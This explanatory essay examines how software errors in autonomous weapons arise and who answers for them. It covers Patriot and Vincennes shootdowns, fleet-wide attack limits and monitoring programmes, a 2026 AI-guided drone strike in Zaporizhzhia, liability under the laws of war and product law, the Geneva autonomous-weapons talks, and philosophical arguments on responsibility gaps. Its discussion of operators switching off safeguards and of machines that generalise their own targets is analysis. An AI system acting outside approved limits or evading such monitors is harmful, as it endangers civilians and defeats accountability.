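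In 2003, Patriot batteries killed three aircrew and successfully engaged nine ballistic missiles. If those missiles would otherwise have killed more than three people in total, the batteries saved more lives than they took. One missile had killed 28 people at Dhahran. Switching the Patriots off was therefore not a safe choice, but this does not excuse the shootdowns, since a better system might have stopped the missiles and spared the aircraft.

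A fault in shared software can also force an army to ground every weapon that uses it. If a correction took 15 days to write and deliver, as it did for the Patriot's clock, an army with 500 identical drones could fly none of them for two weeks. Using two different versions of the software might keep half of them flying, but it would cost more, and separately written programs often share mistakes.

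Operators who distrust a system may also disable the parts that protect them. Sailors on the destroyer USS John S. McCain regularly switched off touch screens to avoid moving the rudder by accident. The captain did not understand some of the automated functions and habitually ran the navigation system in a backup mode that removed built-in safeguards. In August 2017, confusion over the controls in that mode led to a collision with an oil tanker, killing ten sailors. Ding attributes the crew's habits to a design that ignored their needs. A drone's crew might likewise disable a control programme that intervenes too often.

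### Limiting the damage

Some measures limit the harm from a mistake even if nobody predicted it. Scharre thought that armies could already use autonomous weapons lawfully against military vehicles where no civilians were present, if they limited the weapons' use enough in time and space. Commanders can also limit the number of attacks, and they have legal duties when they choose any of these limits.

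| Limit | Harm it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Attacks beyond a boundary | Targets escape by crossing it |
| Time | Attacks after conditions have changed | The weapon may expire before a target appears |
| Attacks per weapon | One faulty weapon attacking repeatedly | More weapons for the same number of targets |
| Attacks by the whole fleet before a review | The same fault causing hundreds of wrongful attacks | Delay while people check the results |

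The last limit matters most for identical weapons. If all 500 drones must stop for a review after 20 attacks in total, they can make at most 20 wrongful attacks, and would make about two if one attack in ten is wrongful. But the review is useful only if analysts recognise the wrongful attacks. If they recognise three in ten, they have a 51 per cent chance of catching at least one of the two (1 − 0.7²). Stopping after 60 attacks would give them about six to find and raise the chance to 88 per cent, but about four more wrongful attacks would have taken place.

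A separate monitor can enforce all four limits, since it only has to check positions, clocks and counters. The limits don't make an individual attack more likely to be right, so they suit an attacking drone, which can usually wait, better than a system that protects people from incoming missiles. A Patriot that stopped for a review during a large missile attack would leave those people undefended. Hawley accepts that only a highly automated system could cope with such an attack.

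An army might allow automatic fire only against ballistic missiles and require a person's approval for everything else. That would help protect aircraft like the Tornado, but the battery that shot down the F/A-18 was already in an automatic mode meant for ballistic missiles. To protect its pilots from false tracks, the army would also have to route them away from its batteries, which would leave soldiers near those batteries with less air support.

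## Who answers in law when weapons software errs

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times reported in August that artificial intelligence had guided the drone without a pilot. If so, these are the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone that selects its own target. Several bodies of law could apply to the strike, and they treat software errors very differently.

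### What the drone was meant to hit

Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026) reports that operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and choose its exact target on arrival. The target was "most likely" the propane tanks, which the software had learned to recognise. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there.

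The evidence for autonomy is fairly strong. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains that the drone flew in a group of about six, which carried cameras but no antennas and transmitted no radio signals. A missing antenna rules out a remote pilot, but it doesn't show that a drone chose its own target, because a drone can fly to fixed coordinates. The software is better evidence. Ukrainian officials said the onboard computer was not encrypted, and that they found terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

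All these findings come from one side in the war. Reporters photographed computers from two other drones, and the chipmaker Nvidia confirmed that they were its Jetson Orin model. But Meduza notes that the Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Nobody has explained publicly why that drone hit the building. The cause might have been a coding error, a perception error, an oversight about tall buildings, or a gust of wind.

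It is also unclear whether the station supplied the Ukrainian army. Under Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains most of the rules on targeting, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. When in doubt, attackers must presume that an object normally used by civilians is civilian. Kramer quotes no military reason for the strike, and local officials said that Russia had been aiming test drones at civilian objects such as petrol pumps.

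If the station was purely civilian, the attack was unlawful before the software made any mistake. A drone that worked perfectly would have blown up the propane tanks and might have killed more people. The software error matters much more if the station was fuelling military tanks and the attackers knew it.

### Precautions before launch

Article 57 of the protocol sets out the duty of precaution in attack. Planners must do everything feasible to verify the target, take constant care to spare civilians, and choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. "Feasible" generally means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the protocol.

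These duties apply to conduct, not results. If planners took every feasible precaution and an unforeseeable fault sent the drone into a wall, the deaths would not breach Article 57, but the software error would not excuse planners who had neglected a feasible precaution.

Nobody can cancel an attack by a drone that has no radio link. The weapon may still be lawful, since jamming can make a link useless and a missile in flight often cannot be recalled either. But the decisions made before launch matter more. The planners could have chosen an hour when few people were about, used a smaller charge, or programmed the drone to turn away if a building blocked its path.

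Testing an experimental weapon over an inhabited city is hard to reconcile with constant care. Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert whom Kramer quotes, said the fatal drone was trained "in virtual reality". If its makers did not also test it around real buildings, away from people, they omitted an obvious precaution.

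Castellanos-Jankiewicz goes further and argues that Article 57 requires the choices of machine learning systems to be predicted and explained in advance, which nobody can fully do. The article does not explicitly require this. It requires planners to verify targets and limit expected harm, which they can sometimes do without predicting each choice, for example on an empty sea. In a city, they need to know much more about what the drone might do.

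### The state

A state is responsible for breaches of its international obligations that are attributable to it, including those committed by its armed forces. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I also makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its forces do. Russia could not avoid responsibility by arguing that a computer selected the target, because its forces launched the weapon.

A state can be responsible without proof of intent or negligence, unless the obligation in question requires fault. Breaching the duty to take precautions involves some lack of care, so an unforeseeable software error might not breach it. States can also plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event or irresistible force that makes it materially impossible to comply. This defence would rarely help with a software fault, because it is unavailable to a state that took the risk of the event happening.

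In 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. The missile crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but the European Court of Human Rights still held Russia responsible in July 2025. The court cannot hear a similar complaint about Zaporizhzhia, because Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022.

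A state can also be held liable for an unlawful invasion, whether or not its weapons software erred. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council held Iraq liable for direct losses from the unlawful invasion, and a UN commission paid claimants about $52 billion. They did not have to show that each missile or shell had broken the rules of war. If Russia had to pay for its invasion of Ukraine on the same basis, the three families' claims would not depend on why the drone hit the building. The Council of Europe set up a register of damage in 2023 to record such claims, but recording a claim does not oblige Russia to pay it.

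### Individual crimes

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage. Russia is not a party to the treaty, but the court has jurisdiction over war crimes on Ukrainian territory. In 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian figures, including the former defence minister Sergei Shoigu, over strikes on Ukraine's electricity network.

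Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". After an early ruling to the contrary, ICC judges have read this as requiring virtual certainty. That standard excludes recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". If the station was civilian and the operators knew it, a prosecutor would not need to prove that anyone intended those deaths, because intentionally directing an attack against a civilian object is itself a crime. The crime does not require the weapon to hit that object, so the fact that a building stopped the drone would not excuse the people who sent it.

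The result changes if the operators honestly believed that the station was supplying the army. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it left the person without the required intent or knowledge. The mistake need not be reasonable, although a court is less likely to believe that someone made an absurd one. If the operators expected the drone to hit the tanks without excessive civilian harm, and a hidden fault sent it into the building, they would probably have committed no crime under the statute. The programmer who made an honest coding error would not have committed one either.

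People also benefit from the same rule when no autonomous software is involved. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. American personnel had watched an aid worker load water containers into a car and mistook them for explosives. An Air Force inspector general found no violation of law, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

Some other tribunals have accepted a lower standard. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić for attacks on civilians in Sarajevo and held that a person who attacks civilians recklessly does so "wilfully". An officer who knew that the drone often hit buildings but still sent it into a crowded street could be guilty by that standard, though perhaps not under the ICC's reading of Article 30.

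An officer can also escape criminal liability for a software error despite knowing that errors were almost certain to happen. Suppose an officer sends 500 drones on separate attacks and knows that each has a one-in-100 chance of killing civilians by mistake. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. The officer is virtually certain that some civilians will die, but not that any particular attack will kill them. Courts normally judge a particular attack, so this knowledge probably would not prove intent. If it did, it would also prove intent for many officers who order thousands of artillery strikes.

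### The commander

Commanders who order a crime are directly liable for it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute also makes them liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a lower standard than Article 30's, so it covers some commanders who were merely negligent.

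Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes commanders answerable only for crimes committed by their subordinates. A drone cannot commit a crime because it has no intent or knowledge. If its operators also lacked the required intent, there is no crime for which the commander could answer, even if the commander never asked how the drone performed in tests. The rule therefore makes a commander more answerable for a soldier who deliberately shoots civilians than for a drone that kills the same people by mistake.

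Command responsibility is still relevant if the operators deliberately attacked a civilian petrol station, or once a pattern of attacks appears. A commander who learns that a crew is programming drones to attack civilian pumps, and lets the crew continue, cannot blame the software. If the crew is acting innocently and only the software is faulty, the commander's failure to withdraw the drone is instead a matter for military discipline or the law on precautions.

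### Suing governments

The families could in theory sue Russia for damages. States normally have immunity in foreign courts for the acts of their armed forces, whether or not a software error caused the harm. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had breached Germany's immunity by allowing claims over Nazi war crimes. But Ukraine's Supreme Court held in April 2022 that Russia could not rely on immunity against claims for damage caused by its aggression. Ukrainian families can therefore win a judgment at home, but other states may refuse to enforce it against Russian property.

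American law also protects the federal government. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for many kinds of negligence but excludes claims arising from the "combatant activities" of its forces in time of war. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of some of the passengers sued both the government and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992. Governments have often paid victims when no court could make them, and in a 1996 settlement with Iran, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting liability.

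### Suing manufacturers

Nobody has publicly identified the company that wrote the drone's targeting software, which would be an obvious defendant, and a Russian court is unlikely to help Ukrainian families. Nvidia is easier to identify but would be harder to hold liable. Nvidia says that the drone's computer is a consumer product for students and developers, that it does not sell the computer in Russia, and that resellers offer it widely. No one has suggested that the chip malfunctioned, so a claimant would have to show that Nvidia failed to take reasonable care over who obtained its products. Ukrainian victims of other strikes made a similar claim against Intel, AMD and Texas Instruments in a Texas court in December 2025.

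Suppose instead that an American company had built the drone for the US Army. It could use the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash into the sea but drowned. The family argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions are met:

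- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The contractor warned the government of any dangers it knew about and the government did not.

The defence therefore depends on what kind of error caused the harm.

| Cause | Does the defence protect the manufacturer? |
|---|---|
| Coding error | Probably not, because the software departs from its specification |
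| Oversight in the approved specification | Yes, unless the manufacturer knew of the danger and kept quiet |
| Perception error | Possibly, if the government approved a precise standard and the network met it |
| Operator error | It may not be needed, unless the controls were badly designed |

Under the government contractor defence, a manufacturer may owe nothing if the harm results from an Army-approved specification that fails to account for tall buildings, though it may have to pay if its engineer leaves out a minus sign. The defence is poorly suited to neural networks. A contract might require a network to recognise 95 per cent of propane tanks, but no official has approved the millions of parameters that do so. A court might decide that such a specification was not precise enough for the government to have considered the feature that failed.

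Even when the defence fails, the family may lose because the harm arose from combat. The 1992 ruling on the Vincennes protected the manufacturers for this reason. Courts have since disagreed about how far contractors share the government's protection, so a family can sue the manufacturer over a coding error but may not win.

### Safeguards as evidence

A control programme that prevents a death also prevents a lawsuit. When it fails, it becomes evidence, and both sides can use it. Suppose that the makers of the Zaporizhzhia drone had run 200 simulated approaches and the drone had hit a building in 10 of them. They added a monitor that made it climb whenever something blocked its path, and the next 200 runs produced only one collision. (These numbers are invented.)

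The defence would argue that the monitor proves care, because the makers found a danger and reduced it tenfold, and that a commander who relied on their tests could hardly have been virtually certain that the drone would hit a building. The prosecution would reply that everyone who read the test report knew the drone could still fail in streets, even with the monitor. A recommendation in the report to keep the drone away from tall buildings would be strong evidence against a commander who ignored it. Evidence that a crew had switched the monitor off to save battery would damage the defence even more.

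Article 30 gives armies an incentive not to test their drones, because an army that never tests has less knowledge for a prosecutor to prove. The duties to take precautions and to review weapons encourage testing, because failing to test can itself be a breach. A related problem is that companies might hesitate to make repairs after an accident if claimants could use those repairs to prove negligence. American civil courts reduce this problem with a rule of evidence that generally prevents such use. The rule does not exclude evidence of safeguards added before the accident, and it does not bind a war crimes court.

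A cheap safeguard can also raise the standard for everyone. Once an army knows how to fit a drone with a reliable geofence for a few hundred dollars, it is harder to argue that confining the drone to an area was not feasible.

### Reviewing a weapon that changes

Article 36 of the protocol requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether its use would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers examine how the weapon is designed to work and how the armed forces expect to use it, but they need not foresee every possible misuse. No international body checks the result, and states do not have to publish it. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

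In a serious review of the Zaporizhzhia drone, the reviewers would have asked why propane tanks were on its target list. A propane tank is not military by nature. Its status depends on who uses it, which a camera on an approaching drone is unlikely to reveal. The reviewers could have limited their approval to places where someone had already established that the tanks were military objectives. It is not publicly known whether Russia reviewed the drone.

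Article 36 does not specify when changed software becomes a new weapon. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons review recommends a new review when a modification alters the weapon's function, including when the weapon has already passed review. For software, the best test is whether a change could undermine the reasons for approval.

| Change after approval | Is a new review needed? |
|---|---|
| The program runs faster but gives the same outputs | Probably not |
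| Engineers retrain the network on more pictures of propane tanks | Yes, if tests show a material change in its errors |
| Engineers add lorries to the list of targets | Yes |
| Commanders move it from open country to a city | Yes, if approval assumed open country |
| The network keeps learning during flight | The reviewed version may no longer exist when the drone attacks |

Lawyers cannot repeat the whole review after every weekly update. They could approve a range of changes in advance, with limits on targets, places and measured error rates, and require a new review when an update falls outside that range. This works only for updates between missions.

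### What the American directive requires

The current US directive on autonomous weapons, dated January 2023, turns some of these general duties into engineering requirements. Developers must rigorously verify the hardware and software, test them realistically, and show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failure.

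The weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander intends. If it cannot, it must stop or seek further input from an operator. A drone without a radio link cannot seek input, so an American version of the Zaporizhzhia drone would have to be able to break off the attack by itself.

When engineers test later changes to the software, they must use automated tools where feasible. Most new autonomous weapons must pass a senior review, which the deputy secretary of defense can waive in cases of urgent military need. Some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks are exempt from the review.

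The directive's requirements are demanding, but it is an internal order that gives victims no right to sue. It can still help them indirectly, because ignoring its tests would be evidence that the armed forces had neglected feasible precautions. The requirements may change when the Pentagon rewrites the directive.

### Is existing law enough?

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, argued in 2013 that existing law can govern autonomous weapons. On this view, even a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers may be lawful in a remote desert with no civilians. People decide how to program a weapon and where to use it, and they remain accountable for both decisions. An officer who programs a drone to attack civilians commits a war crime, as does one who orders a rifleman to attack them.

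Schmitt's argument is a good answer to the claim that machines make human responsibility disappear. It is convincing when the target is a civilian petrol station, because someone made the unlawful choice before the software carried it out. It is weaker when the target is lawful, the planners act honestly and an obscure fault kills somebody. Schmitt can reply that the law also leaves many honest human mistakes unpunished, as it did in Kabul. But when a state replaces pilots with software, one honest mistake can be repeated across a whole fleet.

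Castellanos-Jankiewicz is most worried about drones that lose contact behind enemy lines. Nobody else sees what these drones see, and their operators can say afterwards that they had no control at the decisive moment. Judging operators by what they did before launch, as Article 57 already allows, would partly solve this. Proving what happened is harder, because if the wreckage burns and the drone sent nothing back, investigators may never know whether it followed its instructions. Investigators were lucky that the computer in Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, and an army could encrypt the next one.

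The ICRC wants new rules prohibiting autonomous weapons that are designed or used to attack people, and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on targets, area, duration and place, including restricting targets to objects that are military by nature. That restriction would have ruled out a drone that targets propane tanks, even if its software worked perfectly and the station was supplying the army. It would also rule out some lawful attacks, which is one reason military powers resist it.

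Neither ban would compensate families when a permitted weapon fails. To provide compensation, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts" in 2016. A tort is a civil wrong for which a victim can claim damages. Crootof argued that states should be liable for serious violations of the law of war caused by autonomous weapons, without proof that any person was at fault. In 2022 Crootof widened the proposal to cover all civilian harm in war, whether or not the attack was lawful. Under this version, the families in Zaporizhzhia would not need to prove what the station supplied, what the operators believed or why the drone hit a building.

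Liability without fault would also give armies a financial reason to install better safeguards. If a control programme cut wrongful attacks from one in 100 to one in 900, there would be 10 wrongful attacks in every 9,000 instead of 90. If each wrongful attack killed one person and cost the state $300,000 in compensation, the programme would save $24 million.

States have accepted such liability before. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object is absolutely liable for damage it causes on the ground. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid C$3 million. But wars harm civilians far more often than falling satellites do, so states would have to pay far more. If only autonomous weapons carried the liability, armies might also prefer older shells that kill more people but carry no such liability.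 Crootof's 2022 proposal avoids that problem but would require even more of states.

### Geneva, 2026

A group of government experts has discussed new rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that works by consensus. The group adopted its latest report on 4 September 2026. In a transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, lists the report's main elements, including a common description of lethal autonomous weapon systems, a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures on responsibility and accountability. The report also calls for safeguards throughout a weapon's life, based on the requirement that people can understand how it will be used and what effects to expect.

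The consensus was weaker than that list suggests. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced late changes and that important paragraphs had been deleted. Russia said that existing law fully applies and that states should choose their own forms of human control. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

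Castellanos-Jankiewicz identified two gaps in the report that matter for Zaporizhzhia. The report could let operators avoid responsibility for what a drone does after they lose contact with it, and it assigns no responsibility to the companies that build these systems.

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law was enough. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past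 three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

The decision of 21 November gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the decision a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable, since states have agreed to write a text for the first time after more than ten years of talks, but any one of the treaty's 128 members can still stop it from becoming law.

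## Is it wrong to field a weapon whose errors cannot be eliminated?

Even where the law works as intended, it leaves some deaths from software error with nobody to punish. Whether an army may field such a weapon at all is a moral question, and a common argument that it may not has five steps:

1. Errors in the weapon's software will foreseeably kill some people wrongfully.
2. No safeguard can prevent all of these deaths.
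3. Someone must be answerable for every wrongful death in war.
4. For some of these deaths, nobody is answerable.
5. It is therefore wrong to field the weapon.

The claims about foreseeable and unpreventable deaths are true of almost any autonomous weapon that an army uses near civilians. If a drone hits a wrong target once in 900 attacks, the chance that 9,000 attacks include no such error is about one in 22,000. But artillery also foreseeably kills people by mistake, so anyone who thinks this is enough to condemn a weapon must condemn nearly all weapons. Pacifists accept that conclusion, but for everyone else the argument depends on whether someone must be answerable for each death and whether anyone is.

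### Losing control of a machine that learns

Matthias, who criticised the ethical governor in 2011, had argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between actions. With ordinary machines, this divides responsibility clearly between user and manufacturer. You are at fault if you burn down your house with a candle, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes. Everyone knows what a candle is supposed to do, and that knowledge gives the user control.

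Nobody has such knowledge of a machine that learns in use. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. The rover falls into a hole. No operator steered it there, and the programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the choice of route depended on pictures the rover took after landing. A machine that learns by trial and error also has to make errors, so its designer "must explicitly permit them". Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which seems unrealistic to him, or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of what they do.

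This is tolerable for a rover. Matthias observes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society shares the cost, for example through taxes and insurance. In war, the people who bear the losses usually belong to another society and never agreed to share them.

### Programmer, commander, machine

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding them would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers who could stand trial when there is no pilot and rejects every candidate.

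- **The programmer** may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. An autonomous machine may also make choices that its programmer neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming the programmer for them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- **The commander** accepts a risk by launching the weapon, as with artillery shells that may land off target. But if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame the commander for its choices.
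- **The machine** cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. A machine that could suffer as people do would have the moral standing of a person, and sending it to war in a soldier's place would spare nobody.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but understand too little to be held responsible for what they do. Sparrow argues that killing people when nobody can be held responsible for their deaths means treating them like vermin.

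The aircraft in this story, however, understands what it is doing and bombs deliberately, so the bombing is not an error, whereas the drone that hit the water truck only calculated a score of 0.94. Sparrow accepts that existing weapons are like other long-range weapons that may go astray, for which the commander is responsible. The argument therefore applies less to a drone that misidentifies trucks than to a future weapon that forms its own plans, which is much easier to imagine now than it was in 2007.

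Sparrow also accepts that "accidents do happen" and condemns only weapons for which it is "typically impossible" to hold anyone responsible. Requiring someone to answer for every death would rule out human soldiers too. Heller (2023), a legal scholar, points out that soldiers' honest mistakes already leave a gap in accountability, and that autonomous weapons matter only if they enlarge it. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, agrees that the gap exists but asks why anyone should accept it, since armies may call something a "mistake" when the whole process of choosing targets has failed.

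### The people who choose to launch

Several replies to Sparrow begin with the decision to use the weapon. According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), a commander who could have left the weapon switched off, and who could foresee that it might err, can be blamed if it does. Wood (2024) similarly holds that in almost all cases someone is plainly responsible for deploying the weapon and for the consequences. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) use the comparison with child soldiers against Sparrow. They argue that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed them, is responsible for the people they killed, and that the children's limited independence does not excuse him.

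This is convincing about a commander who launches a weapon without knowing how it will behave, but less so about an officer who knew that the drone erred once in 900 attacks, had good reason to think that rate acceptable, and followed every instruction. That officer has to justify the launch, but may have a good justification and so not be to blame. Much of the dispute about responsibility gaps confuses being answerable in this sense with being to blame.

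Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, spreads responsibility across the whole chain of command. For the dusty water truck, that could include the officer who picked the road, the official who set the minimum score at 0.90 and whoever decided not to test the network on dusty trucks. Each of them controlled something, but each can blame the others, and the wrong person may end up with the blame. Bo cites studies of air accidents which found that control had moved to automated systems while responsibility stayed with the pilot.

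An army can reduce both dangers by naming, before any launch, who is responsible for the tests, the settings and the choice of place. If it does not, the army, not the machine, causes the gap in responsibility. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) takes this view of all such gaps.

### A bridge, a drug and a drone

Some deaths may still be nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller explain this with a bridge built for vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. But nobody is to blame for the deaths if a once-in-300-years flood sweeps the bridge away and building it to withstand such a flood would have wasted money needed elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the degree of reliability that a product ought to have its "tolerance level".

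For some products, only a large number of cases can show whether they meet that level. If a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000, a single patient who hallucinates cannot show whether it meets that limit. The same is true of an autonomous weapon. Governments would set its tolerance level, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only in approved conditions. If they all did this and a civilian still died, nobody would be to blame, though somebody might still owe compensation, as the drug company might.

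This is the best answer to the five-step argument, because it explains how a wrongful death can occur without anyone acting wrongly. But we cannot use a permitted rate to tell which deaths it covers. Suppose the standard allows one wrongful attack in 900, so 10 are expected in 9,000 attacks, and an army makes 18. At the permitted rate, chance would produce 18 or more in only about one in 70 such campaigns, so the weapon probably fails the standard. Yet nobody can tell which eight of the 18 attacks were the excess ones.

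Bo notes that states do not agree on an acceptable error rate, so for now an army that claims to have met the tolerance level chose that level itself.

Simpson and Müller set two conditions for any such level. The weapon must put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as is technically feasible. The second condition is stricter. A drone that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers still fails it if the army could have fitted a control programme but didn't.

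### Does self-correction widen the gap?

On Matthias's account, each correction moves a weapon's behaviour further from what any programmer wrote and makes it depend more on what the weapon has encountered in the field. If a drone sees enough burning lorries with blue stripes and learns to attack blue stripes, no person chose that target.

But somebody chose to let the weapon learn. Matthias thought society could not do without machines that learn in use, such as office lifts that adapt to changing traffic. An army can instead freeze the network during each flight and approve every update. Retraining then adds responsible people, because somebody has to label the pictures, run the tests and sign the release. Learning in flight removes these people, but a commander who gives up control they could easily have kept is hardly less to blame for the result.

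What the weapon can learn also matters. Arkin told Weng (2017), in the interview *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that the ethical governor's designers had kept machine learning out of the field because they feared a robot would start to generalise its targets. They did include a simple model of guilt. After a strike does more damage than expected, the robot becomes less likely to fire in similar circumstances, and eventually it stops attacking at all. A weapon that can learn only to hold fire never makes an attack that the approved version would have refused, so the people who approved it remain answerable for everything it does.

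A control programme narrows the responsibility gap, because a person chose each of its rules. If the drone attacks a dusty water truck that the network scored at 0.94, investigators can ask who set the minimum at 0.90 and why, but there is no one to ask why the network gave the truck that score. The official who set the minimum may then take the blame for the network's mistake, as pilots have for the mistakes of their automated systems.

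### Fewer mistakes than soldiers?

Arkin judges such weapons by the number of civilians who die. He argues that a machine that behaves better than soldiers do, even imperfectly, will save lives and is worth developing. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, feels no anger, and can combine more information faster than a person can. It also need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency under stress to fit new information to what one already expects, which may have contributed to the Vincennes disaster.

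Arkin's evidence about soldiers includes a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq. About 10 per cent reported mistreating civilians, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property needlessly, and 17 per cent agreed with treating all non-combatants as insurgents. These figures are disturbing, but they measure cruelty and attitudes, not how often soldiers mistake a water truck for a fuel truck. A machine that feels no anger might make that mistake more often than a soldier would.

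Bo points out that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. An army could collect some by showing soldiers and the drone's software the same scenes of trucks whose loads had been checked, and giving both the same time to judge them. If soldiers got 3 in 100 wrong and the drone 1 in 100, about 770 scenes for each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. This experiment is small enough that an army claiming its drone is better than soldiers has little excuse for not running it.

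Bo's deeper objection is that people and machines increasingly choose targets together and add to each other's mistakes. People label the pictures used to train the software, which then influences what officers decide. Bo cites press reports on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as targets, in which one source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. A fair test would therefore also include soldiers with good software advice and enough time to question it. If they made the fewest mistakes, Arkin's argument would favour them over the autonomous drone.

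### Who bears the errors

A policy can reduce total harm and still leave some people worse off. Simpson and Müller discuss the philosopher James Lenman's example, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, and add a further policy of their own.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
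| Move risk to a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Remove the risk for half and halve it for the rest | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the others | 10 |

Moving the risk saves more lives than halving it for everyone, but it benefits the rest by making a million people five times as likely to die. The last policy is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can work the same way, with the army's own soldiers facing no risk and enemy civilians facing less than before.

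A weapon that kills fewer civilians overall can still put some of them at greater risk. Suppose that in 1,000 attacks pilots would mistakenly kill 2 water company drivers and 28 other civilians, while the drone would kill 8 drivers and 2 others. The drone would reduce deaths from 30 to 10 but make the drivers four times as likely to die. Simpson and Müller accept that anyone who imposes a risk must be able to justify it to each person who bears it. On that principle, the army could not defend the drone by its lower death toll until it had corrected the fault or stopped attacking tankers.

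### When more attacks outweigh fewer errors

An error rate measures mistakes per attack, so it doesn't reflect that an army with cheap drones may attack more often. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes the greater likelihood of wars or killings among the main objections to autonomous weapons. If drones err a third as often as soldiers, they cause fewer wrongful attacks only if the army makes fewer than three times as many attacks.

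| | Attacks | Share that are wrongful | Wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1,000 | 3% | 30 |
| Drones, used as often | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Drones, used four times as often | 4,000 | 1% | 40 |

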